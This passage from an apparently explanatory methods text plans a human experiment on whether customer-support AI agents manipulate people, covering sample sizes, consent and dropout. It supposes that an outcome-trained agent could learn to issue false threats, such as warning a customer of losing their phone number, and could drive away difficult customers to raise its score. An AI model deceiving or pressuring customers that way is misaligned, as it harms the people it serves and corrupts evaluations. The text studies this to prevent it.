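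Each participant can do several tasks, but conversations with the same person tend to be similar. If each person does four tasks and the correlation between a person's results is 0.1, the experiment needs about 30% more conversations, or roughly 510 per agent, from about 130 people. That is fewer than the 451 participants in Zhou and colleagues' study, but the correlation could be higher, and the experiment would then need more people.

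Simulated runs can be repeated enough times to measure the simulators' gaps almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty about distortion comes from the human sample. With 390 people per agent, the 95% interval around the human gap extends about seven points either way. In the invented table, that gives a range of about 13 to 27 points, which excludes the gaps from simulators A and C but not B. Simulator B could still distort the gap by several points in either direction.

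Testing whether the gap differs between two groups of people, such as speakers of two dialects, requires a much larger sample. Detecting a 10-point difference between their gaps takes about 780 people in each of four combinations of agent and dialect, or roughly 3,100 in all. Most studies couldn't recruit that many people for more than one or two comparisons.

### Consent

Researchers who study influence try to change what participants think or do, and people should be able to refuse that. The simplest approach is to warn both groups in the same way that they will talk to an AI system that may try to influence them, without saying which agent they have. The experimenter then explains the difference between the agents afterwards.

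The warning may make people more guarded than ordinary customers, and those who most dislike being influenced may decline to take part. The first effect would probably make the gap look too small, and the second would probably make it look too large. An experimenter could avoid both by testing the agents on people who don't know they are in an experiment, but those people couldn't refuse to take part. If the agent also lied to them or used details of their private lives, they might be harmed before anyone told them. More natural data doesn't justify this, especially when the research is meant to find out whether AI systems can work well without manipulating people.

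Participants who consent to talk to a persuasive AI also haven't consented to everything it might say. An agent trained on outcomes alone could learn to make the false threat about losing a phone number. The experimenter can screen both agents' messages for false claims and threats before participants see them, and use simulators to study what happens without the screen. The human experiment would then measure the gap between a blind agent and an honest aware one. That is arguably the more useful comparison for a company choosing a support agent, since it shouldn't deploy one that lies.

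Participants must also be free to leave at any point without losing their pay. The experimenter should count each early exit as a failure for the agent, unless the participant withdraws their data. Dropping these sessions would raise the score of an agent that drove away its most difficult customers.
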